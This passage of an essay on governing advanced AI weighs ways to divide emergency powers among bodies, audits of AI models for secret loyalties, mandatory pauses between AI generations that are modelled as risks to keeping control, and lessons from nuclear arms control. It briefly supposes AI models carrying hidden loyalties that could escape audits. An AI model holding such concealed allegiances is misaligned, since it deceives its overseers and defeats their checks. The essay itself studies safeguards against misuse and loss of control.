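| Who has to agree | Chance that corrupt bodies can use the power | Chance that nobody can use it within an hour |
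|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 14% | 0.1% |
| Two of the three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27% |

The best row depends on the purpose. A false alarm at one data centre does limited harm, so any one body might have the power to halt that centre. Cutting off a country's electricity can kill people, so two or three bodies should have to agree to it. Restarting a dangerous system can usually wait, which is a reason to require all three to agree.

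Davidson and colleagues would divide control of the AIs too. Developers would train them to refuse to help with a coup, even when those in charge order it. Several companies would supply the army's AIs, and outsiders would see how a laboratory uses its own best models. Auditors would check the AIs for secret loyalties, although they might miss a well-hidden one. METR and Redwood's discovery at OpenAI shows that outside auditors can find things the staff have missed. Audits take time, so a company that allows them may fall behind one that does not.

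The drawbacks of a compulsory wait between generations are easier to calculate. If a new generation of AI arrives every six months, there are ten in five years. A 14-day wait before each would reduce that to nine, and a 90-day wait to six. If control has a 5% chance of failing at each handover, the chance of still being in control after five years would rise from 60% to 63% with the shorter wait, or 74% with the longer one. With the longer wait, the public would miss about four generations of better medicine and science over those five years, and a rival who did not wait would gain an advantage.

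Expiry dates protect against rulers who cling to emergency powers. Buterin's proposal to stop AI chips unless three international bodies renew their permission every week combines an expiry date with divided authority. But a safeguard that expires may lapse after a few quiet years because nobody bothers to renew it. Lawmakers could therefore let powers over citizens, such as searches and surveillance, lapse unless a legislature renews them, but keep duties on developers, such as audits and incident reports, in force until a legislature repeals them.

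### How far nuclear weapons are a guide

The control of nuclear weapons is the best evidence that people can keep up expensive precautions for decades. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and only about nine countries have them. Governments still pay for inspections and guards, although most of the people who remember Hiroshima have died.

AGI would be harder to restrain than nuclear weapons. Governments lose little by keeping warheads locked up, but locking up AGI could mean losing income and disrupting hospitals that depend on it. AGI could be copied onto other machines. Anthropic argued in June that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever quietly continues while others pause could take the lead. AGI could also do more than a nuclear arsenal to help its owner dispense with soldiers, officials and taxpayers at home.

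False alarms are less dangerous with AI than with nuclear weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide and correctly judged the report false. If his superiors had believed it and fired back, they would have started a nuclear war. A developer that stops a training run because of a false alarm loses some days of work.
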